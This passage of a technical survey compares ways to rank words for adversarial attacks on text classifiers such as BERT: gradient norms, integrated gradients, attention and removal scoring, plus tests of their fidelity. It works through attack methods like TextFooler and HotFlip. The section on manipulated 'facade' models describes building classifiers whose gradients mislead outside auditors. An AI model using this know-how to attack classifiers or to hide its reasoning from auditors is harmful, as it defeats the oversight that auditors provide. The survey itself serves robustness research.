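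The choice between L1 and L2 length seems to matter little in practice. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted made-up tokens that determined the label into training texts, and checked whether each score ranked those tokens highest. For BERT, both L1 and L2 lengths found 87% to 100% of them across nine combinations of dataset and rule. Averaging the numbers in the gradient found only 34% to 46%, presumably because positive and negative numbers cancel out. Gradient times input found only 29% to 59%, although it did much better on a recurrent network. These experiments test whether a score finds tokens that decide the label alone or in pairs, which is simpler than ranking the words of an ordinary review.

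Wang and colleagues take the absolute value of gradient times input and divide by the total, so that the scores in a text add up to 1. Taking the absolute value changes the ranking, although dividing doesn't. For example, it moves a word with a score of −0.3, whose removal should make the model more confident, ahead of a word with a score of 0.2. An attacker who wants to approximate removal scoring should therefore keep the sign.

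When a model splits a word into pieces, each piece has its own gradient. Yoo and Qi take the L1 norm of each piece's loss gradient and average the norms. Ranking words this way roughly halved TextFooler's running time. The TextAttack code instead averages the gradient vectors and then takes the L1 norm. If a word's two pieces have gradients of (0.3, −0.1) and (−0.3, 0.1), Yoo and Qi's method gives the word a score of 0.4, but the TextAttack code gives it zero because the vectors cancel.

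*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2025), a method for detecting altered texts, adds up the L2 lengths instead, which gives words with many pieces higher scores. Adding fits the first-order estimate better than averaging does, because replacing a word changes all its pieces, and the estimated effect of changing several embeddings at once is the sum of their separate effects.

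The white-box version of TextBugger uses the Jacobian, a table with the derivative of every class's confidence with respect to every word. Li and colleagues score each word by its entry for the predicted class and sort the words by score. This requires only one column of the table, which takes one backward pass, while the full table for K classes would usually take K. Their formula uses a single number for each word but doesn't define how to compute it from the word's gradient vector. Anyone reimplementing the attack has to choose between the vector's length, which ignores signs, and a measure that keeps them, such as gradient times input.

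### Averages over several gradients

A gradient describes the model at one point, but two common methods average gradients at several points. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) lists both methods and gradient times input among the white-box ways to find influential words.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients. The method starts from a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information. For text they recommend setting every embedding to zero. The program then moves all the embeddings from the baseline b to the real text in m equal steps, computes the gradient after each step, and averages:

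score(i) = (e_i − b_i) · (average of g_i over the m steps)

A model that squares its single input number has a gradient of 6 at an input of 3. Gradient times input is then 18, twice the true change in output of 9 from a baseline of 0. With three steps, the gradients at 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 4 and 6, and multiplying their average of 4 by the input gives a score of 12. With 20 steps the score is 9.45, and it approaches 9 as the steps get smaller.

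With enough steps, the word scores add up to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking this sum and adding steps if it is off. They usually needed 20 to 300 steps to come within 5%, and used up to 1,000 for a translation model. Wang and colleagues used 10 and found that the number of steps had little effect on their results.

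Integrated gradients divide the total change in a model's output from the baseline among the inputs, so they don't estimate the effect of removing each word. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, with a baseline of zero for both. Setting either input to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so both have a removal score of 1. Integrated gradients give the first input a score of 1 and the second a score of 0, because the first is smaller at every point on the path after the baseline.

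The difference can help an attacker when words are redundant. In the earlier review, the confidence was the larger of two signals, 0.95 from "brilliant" and 0.90 from "wonderful", so removing "brilliant" lowered it by only 0.05. With a baseline of 0.5 for each signal, integrated gradients give "brilliant" the full 0.45 increase over the baseline, though "wonderful" still scores 0.

The baseline affects the results. In Bastings and colleagues' tests on BERT, a baseline of zeros gave the same results as gradient times input, with either 100 or 1,000 steps. With a baseline of mask tokens and raw scores as the output, the method found 47% to 99% of the planted tokens, still well below the result for plain gradient length.

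*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise to n copies of the input and averages their gradients, because the gradients of image classifiers fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person. Judging by eye, Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked best and that using more than 50 copies brought little improvement. For text, the attacker adds the noise to the embeddings and can use the averaged gradient in any of the scores above.

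Each of these gradients needs its own forward and backward pass. With 50 steps or copies, either method takes 50 forward and 50 backward passes, while removal scoring takes 21 forward passes for a 20-word sentence, including one for the original. On short texts, these averages therefore take more computation than removal scores. Smilkov and colleagues also tried applying SmoothGrad to integrated gradients, which multiplies the number of copies by the number of steps, so 50 copies with 50 steps each would need 2,500 passes in each direction.

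### Attention weights

During the forward pass, models like BERT also compute attention weights, which look like importance scores. In each layer, every word piece draws information from the others in proportion to these weights, which add up to 1. Each layer has several heads, each with its own set of weights. *Reading Why* (2026) scores each word by averaging the attention it receives over all layers, heads and attending words. This needs access to the model's internals but no backward pass.

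Attention weights show where information flows inside the model, but they aren't specific to any class, so a high weight doesn't show whether the word supports the prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues also note that in a recurrent network with attention, a word can influence the output by other routes. One remedy is to multiply each weight by the derivative of the output with respect to that weight, but this requires a backward pass, which reading the weights alone does not.

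Tuck and Verma compared both kinds of score with gradient length on texts that TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug had already altered. Gradient length was best at locating the words changed by the two word-level attacks, TextFooler and BERT-Attack. Those attacks had picked the words by removal scoring, so the result suggests some agreement between gradients and removal scores. The evidence is indirect because they computed the gradients on the altered texts, while an attacker has to rank the words of the original.

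Attention can also supplement removal scoring. *Deceiving Question-Answering Models* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2024) attacks systems that answer questions about a passage. It takes attention weights from a version of the language model T5 trained for question answering and averages them over layers and heads. It puts these and the removal scores on a common scale, adds the two for each word, and replaces the five words with the highest totals. On both datasets where the paper compared the rankings, ranking by the sum lowered the systems' accuracy more than ranking by either score alone, whatever number of words was replaced. Adding attention doesn't reduce the number of queries, because the removal scores still require one for every word in the passage.

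## When the gradient mispredicts the effect of changing a word

A first-order estimate assumes that the slope at the original text stays constant from the old embedding to the new one. When an attack replaces a whole word, the slope can change a great deal between the two.

### The Taylor remainder

Let f(e) be the model's output as a function of one word's embedding e, with the rest of the text fixed. If the embedding moves by d, then

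f(e + d) = f(e) + g · d + R

where the remainder R is everything the first-order estimate leaves out. If the second derivatives exist and are continuous along the step, Taylor's theorem gives

R = ½ dᵀ H(ξ) d

Here H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes from place to place. The point ξ lies somewhere between the old and new embeddings, but the theorem doesn't identify it. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026), a paper on shortening the reasoning that language models write out, derives a bound on this kind of error. If the curvature along the step never exceeds β, then

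|R| ≤ ½ β |d|²

A step a tenth as long has a tenth of the estimated effect but only a hundredth of the possible error.

When the step shrinks the embedding to zero, the error has an exact form, which *Beyond Correlation* (2026) derives for discarding parts of an image:

f(e) − f(0) = g · e − ∫₀¹ t h″(t) dt

Here h(t) is the output when the embedding is t times its normal size. If the output levels off as the word's embedding grows, h″ is negative and gradient times input is too low. If the output gets steeper, gradient times input is too high. In the earlier example of a model that squares its input, gradient times input was twice the true change.

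Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, expect large errors in text classifiers partly because the embeddings of synonyms may not be close together. Even strict similarity rules allow large changes to the embedding. Two embeddings of equal length L with a cosine similarity of 0.7, TextFooler's minimum, are √(2 − 1.4) × L = 0.77L apart, so swapping one word for the other moves the embedding about three-quarters as far as setting it to zero would. TextFooler also measures similarity in its own counter-fitted space, and the words may be further apart in the target model's embedding space.

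The other reason is that a network's slope can change sharply over a short distance. Many networks use the function ReLU, which outputs max(0, u), so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at u = 0. If u is 0.1 and a word swap lowers it by 2, the gradient predicts that the output will fall by 2, but it falls by only 0.1. BERT uses a rounded version of ReLU, so its second derivatives exist, but the slope still goes from about 0 to about 1 within a few units.

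The first-order estimate also ignores how words interact. Lei and colleagues prove that choosing the best set of words to change is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently. The problem becomes easy under the first-order estimate because the estimated effects of separate changes add up. But when an attacker changes two words at once, the remainder contains the term d₁ᵀ H₁₂ d₂, where H₁₂ describes how changing one word alters the slope for the other. Redundant words such as "brilliant" and "wonderful" make this term large. Removal scores also omit it.

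### Words whose effect has levelled off

Suppose two words send signals a and b to a model whose output is

3 · tanh(2a) + 0.8b

and both signals equal 1. The function tanh rises steeply near zero and flattens out as it approaches 1. Setting a to zero lowers the output by 3 · tanh(2) = 2.89, and setting b to zero lowers it by 0.8, so the first word matters much more.

The gradient gives the opposite order. The slope with respect to a is 6 × (1 − tanh²(2a)), which is only 0.42 at a = 1, while the slope with respect to b is 0.8 everywhere. The first word has such a strong effect that the output now responds only weakly to small changes in it, which researchers call saturation.

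| Score | First word | Second word |
|---|---|---|
| True fall when the signal goes to zero | 2.89 | 0.80 |
| Gradient times input | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| Gradient times input, corrected with the second derivative | 1.24 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients from zero, 4 steps | 2.19 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients from zero, 20 steps | 2.75 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients from zero, very many steps | 2.89 | 0.80 |

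Integrated gradients give the right answer because they include the steep part of the curve. With four steps, the slopes for the first word are 4.72, 2.52, 1.08 and 0.42, which average 2.19. More steps bring the average closer to 2.89. This limit equals the removal score here because the model adds the two words' contributions separately, which real classifiers generally don't do.

Saturation of the final probability is less harmful. With two classes, it shrinks every word's gradient by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. Saturation changes the ranking only when it occurs inside the network and affects some words more than others.

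Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, propose using second derivatives to catch effects that the gradient misses. In the table this corrects the order, though the score is still less than half the true effect. The correction can also fall far short in flat regions, as in their own example, the function log(1 + exp(u)). At u = −5, raising u by 6 increases the output by 1.31. The gradient predicts an increase of 0.04, and adding the second derivative raises the prediction only to 0.16, because the curvature there is also tiny. Their full method also masks each token in turn, so it loses the main advantage of a gradient score, which is that it takes little computation.

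*GrAInS* (2025), which uses word scores to steer language models, found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried. The scores still depend on the baseline, and *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists four baselines in use: zeros, the mask token, the padding token and the average embedding. It also repeats the objection that points on the straight path between a baseline and a real word don't correspond to any text.

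One variant in that list moves only the scored word, starting from the mask token. With enough steps, its score equals the change in output from masking the word. An attacker can get the same number from a single extra forward pass, so the variant has no advantage for ranking.

### A long gradient in the wrong direction

A gradient's length gives the largest possible effect of a small step, but the attacker can only step towards permitted replacements. In the invented example below, each word has one permitted synonym.

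| | "gripping" | "neat" |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the confidence | (0.40, 0) | (0.10, 0.10) |
| Gradient length | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Step to the only synonym | (0, 1.5) | (−1, −0.5) |
| Estimated change in confidence | 0 | −0.15 |

Ranking words by gradient length puts "gripping" first. But replacing it with its synonym moves the embedding at right angles to the gradient, so the swap has no effect to first order, and any effect comes from higher-order terms. Replacing "neat" lowers the estimated confidence by 0.15. Scoring each word by its best permitted swap, as HotFlip does, correctly ranks "neat" above "gripping" with almost no extra computation.

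Unrelated directions in a high-dimensional embedding space are usually close to perpendicular. In 768 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√768 = 0.036, so a swap in a direction unrelated to the gradient would have about 4% of the first-order effect that its length allows. Swaps between real synonyms may be related to the gradient. But ranking words by gradient length works only if the permitted swaps are about equally long and equally well aligned with the gradient for every word, which nothing guarantees.

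The measured effect of changing a word also depends on the replacement. In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) replaced each of 12 tokens in a prompt twice, with different random tokens of the same kind, and recorded how much a language model's preference for its answer changed. They ranked the tokens by effect for each set of replacements, and the two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.59 to 0.71, depending on the model and task. Rankings based on near-synonyms would probably agree better than those based on random tokens, but a single score per word can't be right for every replacement.

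### How stable the rankings are

An attack that ranks words only once keeps using that order while it alters the text. The order therefore has to survive small edits.

Feng and colleagues found that deleting a word may barely change a model's output but greatly change the importance scores of the other words. They call this second-order sensitivity. They repeatedly deleted the lowest-scoring word from a question and recomputed the scores. In one question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the highest score to the lowest after a single deletion. The scores in this example were computed by removing words, so the problem isn't specific to gradients.

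In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) searched for synonym swaps that keep the predicted class but change the word scores as much as possible. They tried up to 15 synonyms per word, on five datasets and six types of classifier. They scored words by the L1 norm of the gradient, by integrated gradients and, where the model had them, by attention weights. In every case, the swaps they found changed the scores more than random swaps did.

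In one film review, changing "excitement" to "arousal" and "power" to "wattage" left the classifier's confidence the same, but the correlation between the old and new integrated gradients was only 0.18. In a news story the correlation fell to −0.07, although one of the swaps replaced "Rumsfeld" with "Clinton", which changes the meaning.

Their attack also ranks words before choosing synonyms, so they tested which step mattered more. Picking words at random but synonyms carefully worked almost as well as the full attack, while ranking the words but picking synonyms at random did only slightly better than choosing both at random. The attack was meant to change explanations rather than labels, so the result may not carry over to attacks that change labels.

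The size of an edit matters as well. In *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022) divide the change in the word scores by the change in the text's meaning, so a high ratio means that a slight edit changed the scores a lot. When they replaced "press" with "hit" in "press the delete key", the ratio was 30. The confidence fell only from 0.99 to 0.95, but the correlation between the new and original scores was −0.05. Replacing "press" with "newspaper", which ruins the sentence, gave a correlation of 0.6 and a ratio of 1.1. A correlation over so few words can vary widely, so this example shows that large changes are possible, but not that they are typical.

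Edits that aren't chosen to change the importance scores seem to disturb them less. *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* (2022) deleted the least important word from each sentence and checked whether the integrated gradients changed substantially while the label stayed the same. This happened in only 7% of sentences after one deletion and in 65 of 755 (about 9%) after two. But an attacker changes the most important words first, which is likely to disturb the remaining scores more.

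Pramanik and colleagues designed two more tests. In one, they added random noise to the embeddings and measured how much each word's score varied. In the other, they compared the word rankings for active and passive versions of the same sentence. They report that their combined method was the most stable in both. The noise test doesn't measure whether the ranking changed, so it can't show how often noise would mislead an attacker.

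Tuck and Verma provide indirect evidence that a ranking becomes less reliable as an attack proceeds. They masked high-scoring words one at a time and measured how far the model's representation of the whole text moved. The average distance was 0.028 for texts that attacks had successfully altered and 0.014 for unaltered texts. Masking random words gave nearly the same ratio. If the model is more sensitive to any change in an altered text, gradients computed on the original text predict the effects of later swaps less accurately. Recomputing the gradient after each swap, as HotFlip does, would help.

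### Gradients made misleading on purpose

Two models can make nearly identical predictions and have very different gradients, because a function can be steep without ever being large. For example, 0.001 · sin(10,000x) stays within 0.001 of zero, but its slope reaches 10. Adding it to a model's output would barely affect any prediction but could dominate the gradient.

Wang and colleagues built language classifiers that exploit this gap. They imagined a developer who wants to hide a model's reasoning from outside auditors. They first trained a small network, called a facade, to give every class about the same probability and to have large gradients on words they chose. One version targeted the first word of each text, and another targeted stop words.

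They then merged the facade with an ordinary BERT classifier by placing the two networks side by side in each layer and adding their outputs. Joining the facade's 256-number embeddings to BERT's 768-number embeddings gave 1,024 numbers, the size used in the larger standard BERT, and that model's code could run the merged model. Because the facade's output favoured no class, the predictions still came from BERT. The merged and original models made the same prediction for 99% of film-review sentences and 98% of sentence pairs in a task that tests whether one sentence follows from another.

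The table shows how often a targeted word received the highest score in the film-review sentences. The first row uses the absolute value of gradient times input.

| Score | First word on top: original → merged | Stop word on top: original → merged |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 8.3% → 99.5% | 13.9% → 97.2% |
| SmoothGrad | 7.9% → 98.3% | 12.5% → 95.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 2.2% → 2.8% | 10.0% → 10.0% |

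SmoothGrad did no better than a single gradient, so the misleading gradients must extend some distance around each text. Integrated gradients were more reliable because they divide the total change in output among the words, and the facade adds almost nothing to that total. But when Wang and colleagues first retrained BERT to have small gradients everywhere, integrated gradients were also misled, ranking the first word highest in 47.8% of sentences. The retrained and merged model was still 92.4% accurate, against 92.7% for the original.

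The manipulation worked less well on question answering, where gradient times input ranked the first word highest in 49% of cases. On a recurrent network, it raised that share from 2% to 81% for film-review sentences.

Because the predictions hardly changed, the experiment also shows how much a bad ranking weakens an attack. On the original model, HotFlip could change the label of 31.7% of the film-review sentences with one swap. On the version that targeted first words, it needed two swaps for 31.4% of the sentences, because it usually wasted the first swap on the first word. On the retrained BERT that targeted stop words, it needed 6.6 swaps on average.

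These models are a worst case and aren't evidence that ordinary training produces misleading gradients. The manipulation also doesn't make a classifier safer, because it leaves removal scores almost unchanged, and an attacker who suspects it can rank the words by removal instead.

### Why the order may survive

An attack that uses gradients only to rank words needs estimates that put the words in the right order, even if their sizes are wrong. If every estimate were half the true effect, the ranking would still be perfect. Errors matter only when they differ enough between words to reverse a pair. If no estimate is off by more than ε, any two words whose true effects differ by more than 2ε stay in the right order. In the saturation example, the first word's true effect is 2.09 larger than the second's, but its estimate is 2.47 too low and the second's is exact, so the gradient ranks the two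 words in the wrong order.

*Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* offers some support for this reply. The paper compares first-order estimates with the measured effect of setting a token's internal state to zero, in a 1.5-billion-parameter language model solving school mathematics problems. The two methods agreed on 72% of the tokens in the top 30% (30% expected by chance) and 81% of those in the top half (50% expected by chance). However, the test zeroes states inside the network rather than word embeddings, and the slope has less room to vary when fewer layers follow the change. The test also checks only which tokens are near the top, not their order. Jin, Dong and Li's results are less encouraging. They found a correlation of only 0.18 to 0.33 between gradient times input and the measured effects of replacements.

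An attack can also recover from some mistakes. If querying the model shows that the top-ranked word has no useful replacement, a program like TextFooler moves on to the next word. But with up to 50 candidates per word, one such mistake on a 20-word sentence could take more queries than ranking all its words by removal.

Lei and colleagues object to first-order estimates, but their own attack still uses gradients, only to choose which words to replace. It picks the words with the largest gradient norms, then chooses the replacements by running the model on the altered texts. A misleading gradient can therefore make the attack target the wrong words, but it can't make an ineffective replacement appear to work.

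## Measuring how well scores match changes in the output

The fidelity of a word-importance score depends on what the score should predict. It could be the effect of deleting one word, of deleting several words together, or of making a replacement that the attack's rules allow. The corresponding falls in confidence are

- for deleting word i: p_y(x) − p_y(x∖i)
- for deleting a set of words S: p_y(x) − p_y(x∖S)
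- for replacing word i: the largest value of p_y(x) − p_y(x with c) over all candidate replacements c

*Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (2021) uses the replacement formula to choose the best candidate for each word, which takes one query per candidate.

These quantities can favour different words. In the invented example below, a model is 90% confident that a review is positive.

| Word | Fall when deleted alone | Fall from best permitted replacement |
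|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| moving | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| tender | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Suppose "moving" and "tender" carry much the same evidence, so that deleting both lowers the confidence by 0.45, while deleting "superb" and either one of them lowers it by 0.35. The best single deletion is "superb", but the best pair is "moving" and "tender", the only pair whose deletion flips the label. An attacker who can only substitute synonyms should start with "tender".

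Removal scoring is exact for single deletions by definition, so it always gets a perfect result on a test that uses removal scores as the standard. Such a test can only measure how closely other scores match removal scores. Work on language models often uses this standard. *AttriBoT* (2024) measures how much less likely a model's answer becomes when one source is removed from its prompt, and looks for ways to approximate that number with less computation. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many calls to the model are enough to approximate the number for every source at once. The standard suits a user who wants to know whether an answer depended on a source. An attacker, however, needs to know the effect of replacing a word, and after the first replacement needs to know it for a text that has already changed.

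### Rank correlation with removal scores

The simplest test compares two rankings of the same words. Kendall's tau counts the pairs of words that both rankings put in the same order and the pairs that they put in opposite orders:

tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones, and about 0 for unrelated ones. The table compares the removal scores from the earlier example "Perfect performance by the actor" with an invented gradient ranking that swaps two neighbouring pairs.

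| Word | Removal score | Rank by removal | Rank by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.59 | 1 | 2 |
| performance | 0.06 | 2 | 1 |
| actor | 0.03 | 3 | 3 |
| by | 0.01 | 4 | 5 |
| the | 0.00 | 5 | 4 |

Five words make 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs. The rankings disagree on the order of two pairs, "perfect"/"performance" and "by"/"the", and agree on the other 8, so tau = (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. Both swaps lower tau equally, but only the first matters to an attacker, because putting "performance" first may waste queries on a word that has little effect.

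Jain and Wallace (2019) made the best-known comparison of this sort in *Attention is not Explanation*. They trained recurrent networks with an attention layer on twelve datasets, including film reviews, news stories, medical records and questions about short passages. For each text they computed attention weights, gradient scores and removal scores. Their gradient score is the absolute value of the derivative with respect to the word's one-hot entry, which equals the absolute value of gradient times input. Their removal score is half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. With two classes, this is the absolute change in confidence.

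The paper focuses on attention, so it reports how well gradients and removal scores agree only relative to how well each agrees with attention. On average, the tau between gradients and removal scores was more than 0.2 higher than the tau between removal scores and attention, and about 0.25 higher than the tau between gradients and attention. The exception was a dataset on whether one sentence follows from another. Averaged over the twelve datasets, attention's tau was about 0.29 with removal scores and 0.32 with gradients. Gradients and removal scores therefore probably had a tau of roughly 0.5 to 0.6, which means they put 75% to 80% of word pairs in the same order.

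*Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), a reply that disputes Jain and Wallace's conclusions about attention, summarises their finding as a good correlation between gradients and removal scores. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* describes it as little correlation among attention, gradient and removal scores, which doesn't fit Jain and Wallace's own account. They may have lowered the agreement between gradients and removal scores by holding the attention weights fixed when computing gradients, since deleting a word also changes the attention that the other words receive.

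Unimportant words can also lower tau, as Jain and Wallace acknowledge. Suppose that only 15 words matter in a 215-word review, and that two scores agree on every pair containing at least one of them but rank the other 200 words at random. Of the 23,005 pairs, 19,900 contain only unimportant words. Agreements and disagreements among those pairs roughly cancel, so tau is about 3,105 / 23,005 = 0.13, even though an attacker would do equally well with either ranking.

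*Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) makes a related objection, that words with nearly equal scores easily swap ranks. It recommends Pearson's r, which compares the scores themselves, and reports higher agreement with it, including on DistilBERT. Suppose the gradient scores in the five-word review were 0.50 for "perfect", 0.06 for "actor", 0.03 for "performance", 0.01 for "the" and 0 for "by". Tau would again be 0.6, but r would be 0.995, mainly because both methods score "perfect" far above the other words. r would stay high even if the other four words were in a useless order, which would be a problem for an attacker who has to change several words.

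*Order in the Court* (2021) extended Jain and Wallace's design to newer scoring methods and to a transformer, the same type of network as BERT. Its subtitle describes explanation methods as "prone to disagreement". The results on recurrent networks therefore shouldn't be taken as an estimate for BERT. Disagreement between two scores also doesn't show which one is wrong, because a correlation treats both rankings alike.

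### Masking the top-ranked words

Another test checks a ranking against the model's behaviour:

1. Rank the words by the score under test.
2. Mask the top 10% and run the model on the result.
3. Mask the same number of randomly chosen words and run the model again.
4. Repeat with 20%, 30% and so on, and compare the two curves.

Masking words in the order of a useful ranking should lower the classifier's confidence or accuracy faster than masking words at random. Because this test masks several words together, it accounts for redundancy between them. But a classifier that wasn't trained on masked text may also react to the unnatural text that masking leaves behind.

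*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* reduces that problem by training RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, to handle masks. The training procedure masks a random share of the words, from none to all, in half of each batch and leaves the other half intact. Accuracy on unmasked text did not drop on any of 16 datasets. In a statistical check of the model's internal values, masked texts were consistent with its training data, with a few exceptions when every word was masked.

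The test then masks the top 10% of words, recomputes the scores on the masked text, masks another 10%, and continues until no words are left. Recomputing accounts for redundant words, since masking one can make another more important. The test measures the area between the accuracy curves for random masking and for masking by rank. Dividing this by the area for an ideal ranking, whose first step would lower accuracy as much as masking every word, gives a percentage. A score of 0% means the ranking is no better than random.

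The table shows results for sentences from film reviews and for bAbI-2, an artificial task in which the answer to a question depends on two facts in a short story. "Unsigned" scores don't indicate whether a word supports the prediction or counts against it.

| Score | Film reviews, unsigned | Film reviews, signed | bAbI-2, unsigned | bAbI-2, signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length (L2) | 40.4 | – | 96.3 | – |
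| Gradient times input | 23.5 | −12.2 | 92.0 | 65.7 |
| Integrated gradients, 20 steps | 45.3 | 105.6 | 98.3 | 136.3 |
| Removal scoring | 54.9 | 171.3 | 96.3 | 136.0 |

Signed scores can exceed 100% because masking only the words that support the correct class leaves the evidence against it. The model then not only loses information but may also favor the wrong class, which is the attacker's goal. On film reviews, keeping the sign roughly tripled the result for removal scoring.

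On film reviews, gradient times input ranked words worse than random when the sign was kept. The sign, which in theory distinguishes words that support the prediction from words that oppose it, was evidently wrong too often. An attacker limited to one backward pass would have done better ranking words by gradient length.

Removal scoring clearly won on film reviews and roughly tied with integrated gradients on bAbI-2, where a few words determine the answer and most methods find them. Part of its lead comes from the test's design, because removal scoring and the test both mask words in the same model, which has learned to handle masked text. A gradient is instead used to predict the effect of masking from the unmasked text. The comparison is also weak evidence about an ordinary target model, whose developer has probably not trained it on heavily masked text.

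A beam search that looked directly for the most damaging masking order reached 187.3% on film reviews, compared with 171.3% for removal scoring. Scoring words one at a time therefore loses little here if the attacker rescores them as the text changes, though most attacks score them only once.

*EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) measures how often the predicted label changes, which is closer to an attacker's goal. The target is an ensemble in which one BERT classifier votes on 1,000 copies of a text, each with 80% of its words masked at random. A word's score is proportional to the share of votes for the predicted label among the copies where that word is not masked. The table gives the share of unaltered texts whose label changed when the highest-scoring 10% of words were deleted.

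| Score | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews | News items |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 12.5% | 6.0% | 2.0% |
| Shapley values | 32.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| EnsembleSHAP | 36.5% | 60.0% | 17.5% |

Shapley values average a word's effect over many subsets of the other words, so they are better suited than single deletions to predicting joint effects. But the comparison favours Wang and Jia's method because their score used the ensemble's votes, while LIME and Shapley values were calculated on the single classifier to save computation and then tested on the ensemble. Wang and Jia did not test gradient scores.

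Deleting the 10% of words that EnsembleSHAP ranked highest changed the label of 98% of full film reviews that TextFooler had already altered. A successful attack often stops soon after the label flips, so many of these texts are probably close to the boundary between classes. A high rate of label changes on attacked texts is therefore weaker evidence of a score's fidelity than the same rate on original texts.

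Some tests also mask everything except the top-ranked words, on the principle that if the ranking is good, these words should be enough to preserve the prediction. Feng and colleagues give a reason to distrust such tests. By repeatedly deleting the least important word, they shortened questions about a passage to an average of 2.3 words without changing the model's answer. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" became "did", and the model's confidence in its answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. A ranking that put "did" first would do well in such a test, although few attackers would choose to change that word first.

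### Masking and then retraining

Retraining is another way to handle unfamiliar masks. The researcher masks the top-ranked words throughout the dataset, trains a new model on the masked texts, and measures its accuracy. Because the new model has seen masks in training, a drop in accuracy should mean the masked words carried information about the label.

The simplest version of this test, which masks the highest-scoring words and retrains the model, can make a correct score look useless when other words carry the same information. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." If the score correctly picks "great", the retrained model can still learn from "liked". They therefore recompute the scores with each retrained model before masking the next 10%, and keep earlier masks in place.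 On an artificial problem with 16 input numbers, four of which carried the same information about the label, recomputing reproduced the correct result and the simpler version did not.

They ran the test on eight datasets, with five training runs for each setting, and summarised the results with the same percentage as in the previous test. These are the results for RoBERTa with unsigned gradient length, gradient times input, and integrated gradients with 50 steps. The medical tasks classify hospital discharge summaries by diagnosis.

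| Dataset | Gradient length | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 |
| Full film reviews | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
| Sentence pairs | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| bAbI-1 | 64.2 | 52.1 | 48.2 |
| bAbI-2 | 57.8 | 48.1 | 42.0 |
| bAbI-3 | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |
| Diabetes | 57.9 | 53.4 | 26.1 |
| Anaemia | 18.2 | 8.8 | 12.5 |

Integrated gradients took about 50 times as much computation as a single gradient and were not reliably better. They scored lower than gradient length on five of the eight datasets, although the uncertainty is large on both medical tasks and on bAbI-3. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the extra computation is rarely worthwhile. Integrated gradients scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on both sets of film reviews, which are common targets in attack research. But they need far more passes than removal scoring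 for a 20-word sentence, so the gain is of little use at that length.

Which gradient score did better also depended on the type of model. On a recurrent network, gradient length scored only 3.1% on full film reviews and 7.6% on the sentences, while gradient times input scored about 28% on both. On RoBERTa, gradient length did better. Bastings and colleagues found the same reversal between BERT and a recurrent network in a quite different test, in which they planted artificial tokens. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) adopted gradient length for BERT because of that result. An attacker who knows only that the target is a neural network can't tell which gradient score to prefer.

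Masking the first 10% or 20% of the words usually caused the largest drop in accuracy. Madsen and colleagues infer that the scores rank the most important words well and become noisy further down. The noise is plausible, but the curve alone doesn't prove it, since a perfect ranking would also cause most of the drop early and leave only unimportant words. Either way, an attack uses the top of the ranking. TextFooler changed about 6% of the words in successful attacks on long film reviews, and 10% to 20% of a 20-word sentence is two to four words.

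Retraining can also mislead, because the masking can leak the label. If "bad" gets a high score only in negative reviews, the program masks it there but leaves it in positive ones such as "not bad at all". The new model can then learn that a visible "bad" means a positive review, so its accuracy may rise. Madsen and colleagues argue that such leaks can make scores look worse than they are, but not better.

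The retrained model isn't the attacker's target, which is a more basic limit. Retraining shows whether the words carry information that some model of that design could use. An attack's success depends on how one fixed model behaves, including any accidental patterns that disappear on retraining. Madsen and colleagues also left out removal scoring, so their results can be used to compare gradient scores with each other but not to decide whether a gradient should replace removal.

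### Tests on large language models

Recent tests use larger models that classify a text by generating a word such as "positive". Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They set the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens to zero and recorded the probability of the correct answer, then repeated the test with only those tokens kept. The table gives the results on full film reviews, as the area under the curve of probability against the number of tokens zeroed or kept.

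| Score | Top tokens zeroed (lower is better) | Only top tokens kept (higher is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.44 | 85.93 | 1.49 |
| Gradient | 84.52 | 84.58 | 0.06 |
| Gradient times input | 82.65 | 84.34 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 81.29 | 92.41 | 11.12 |
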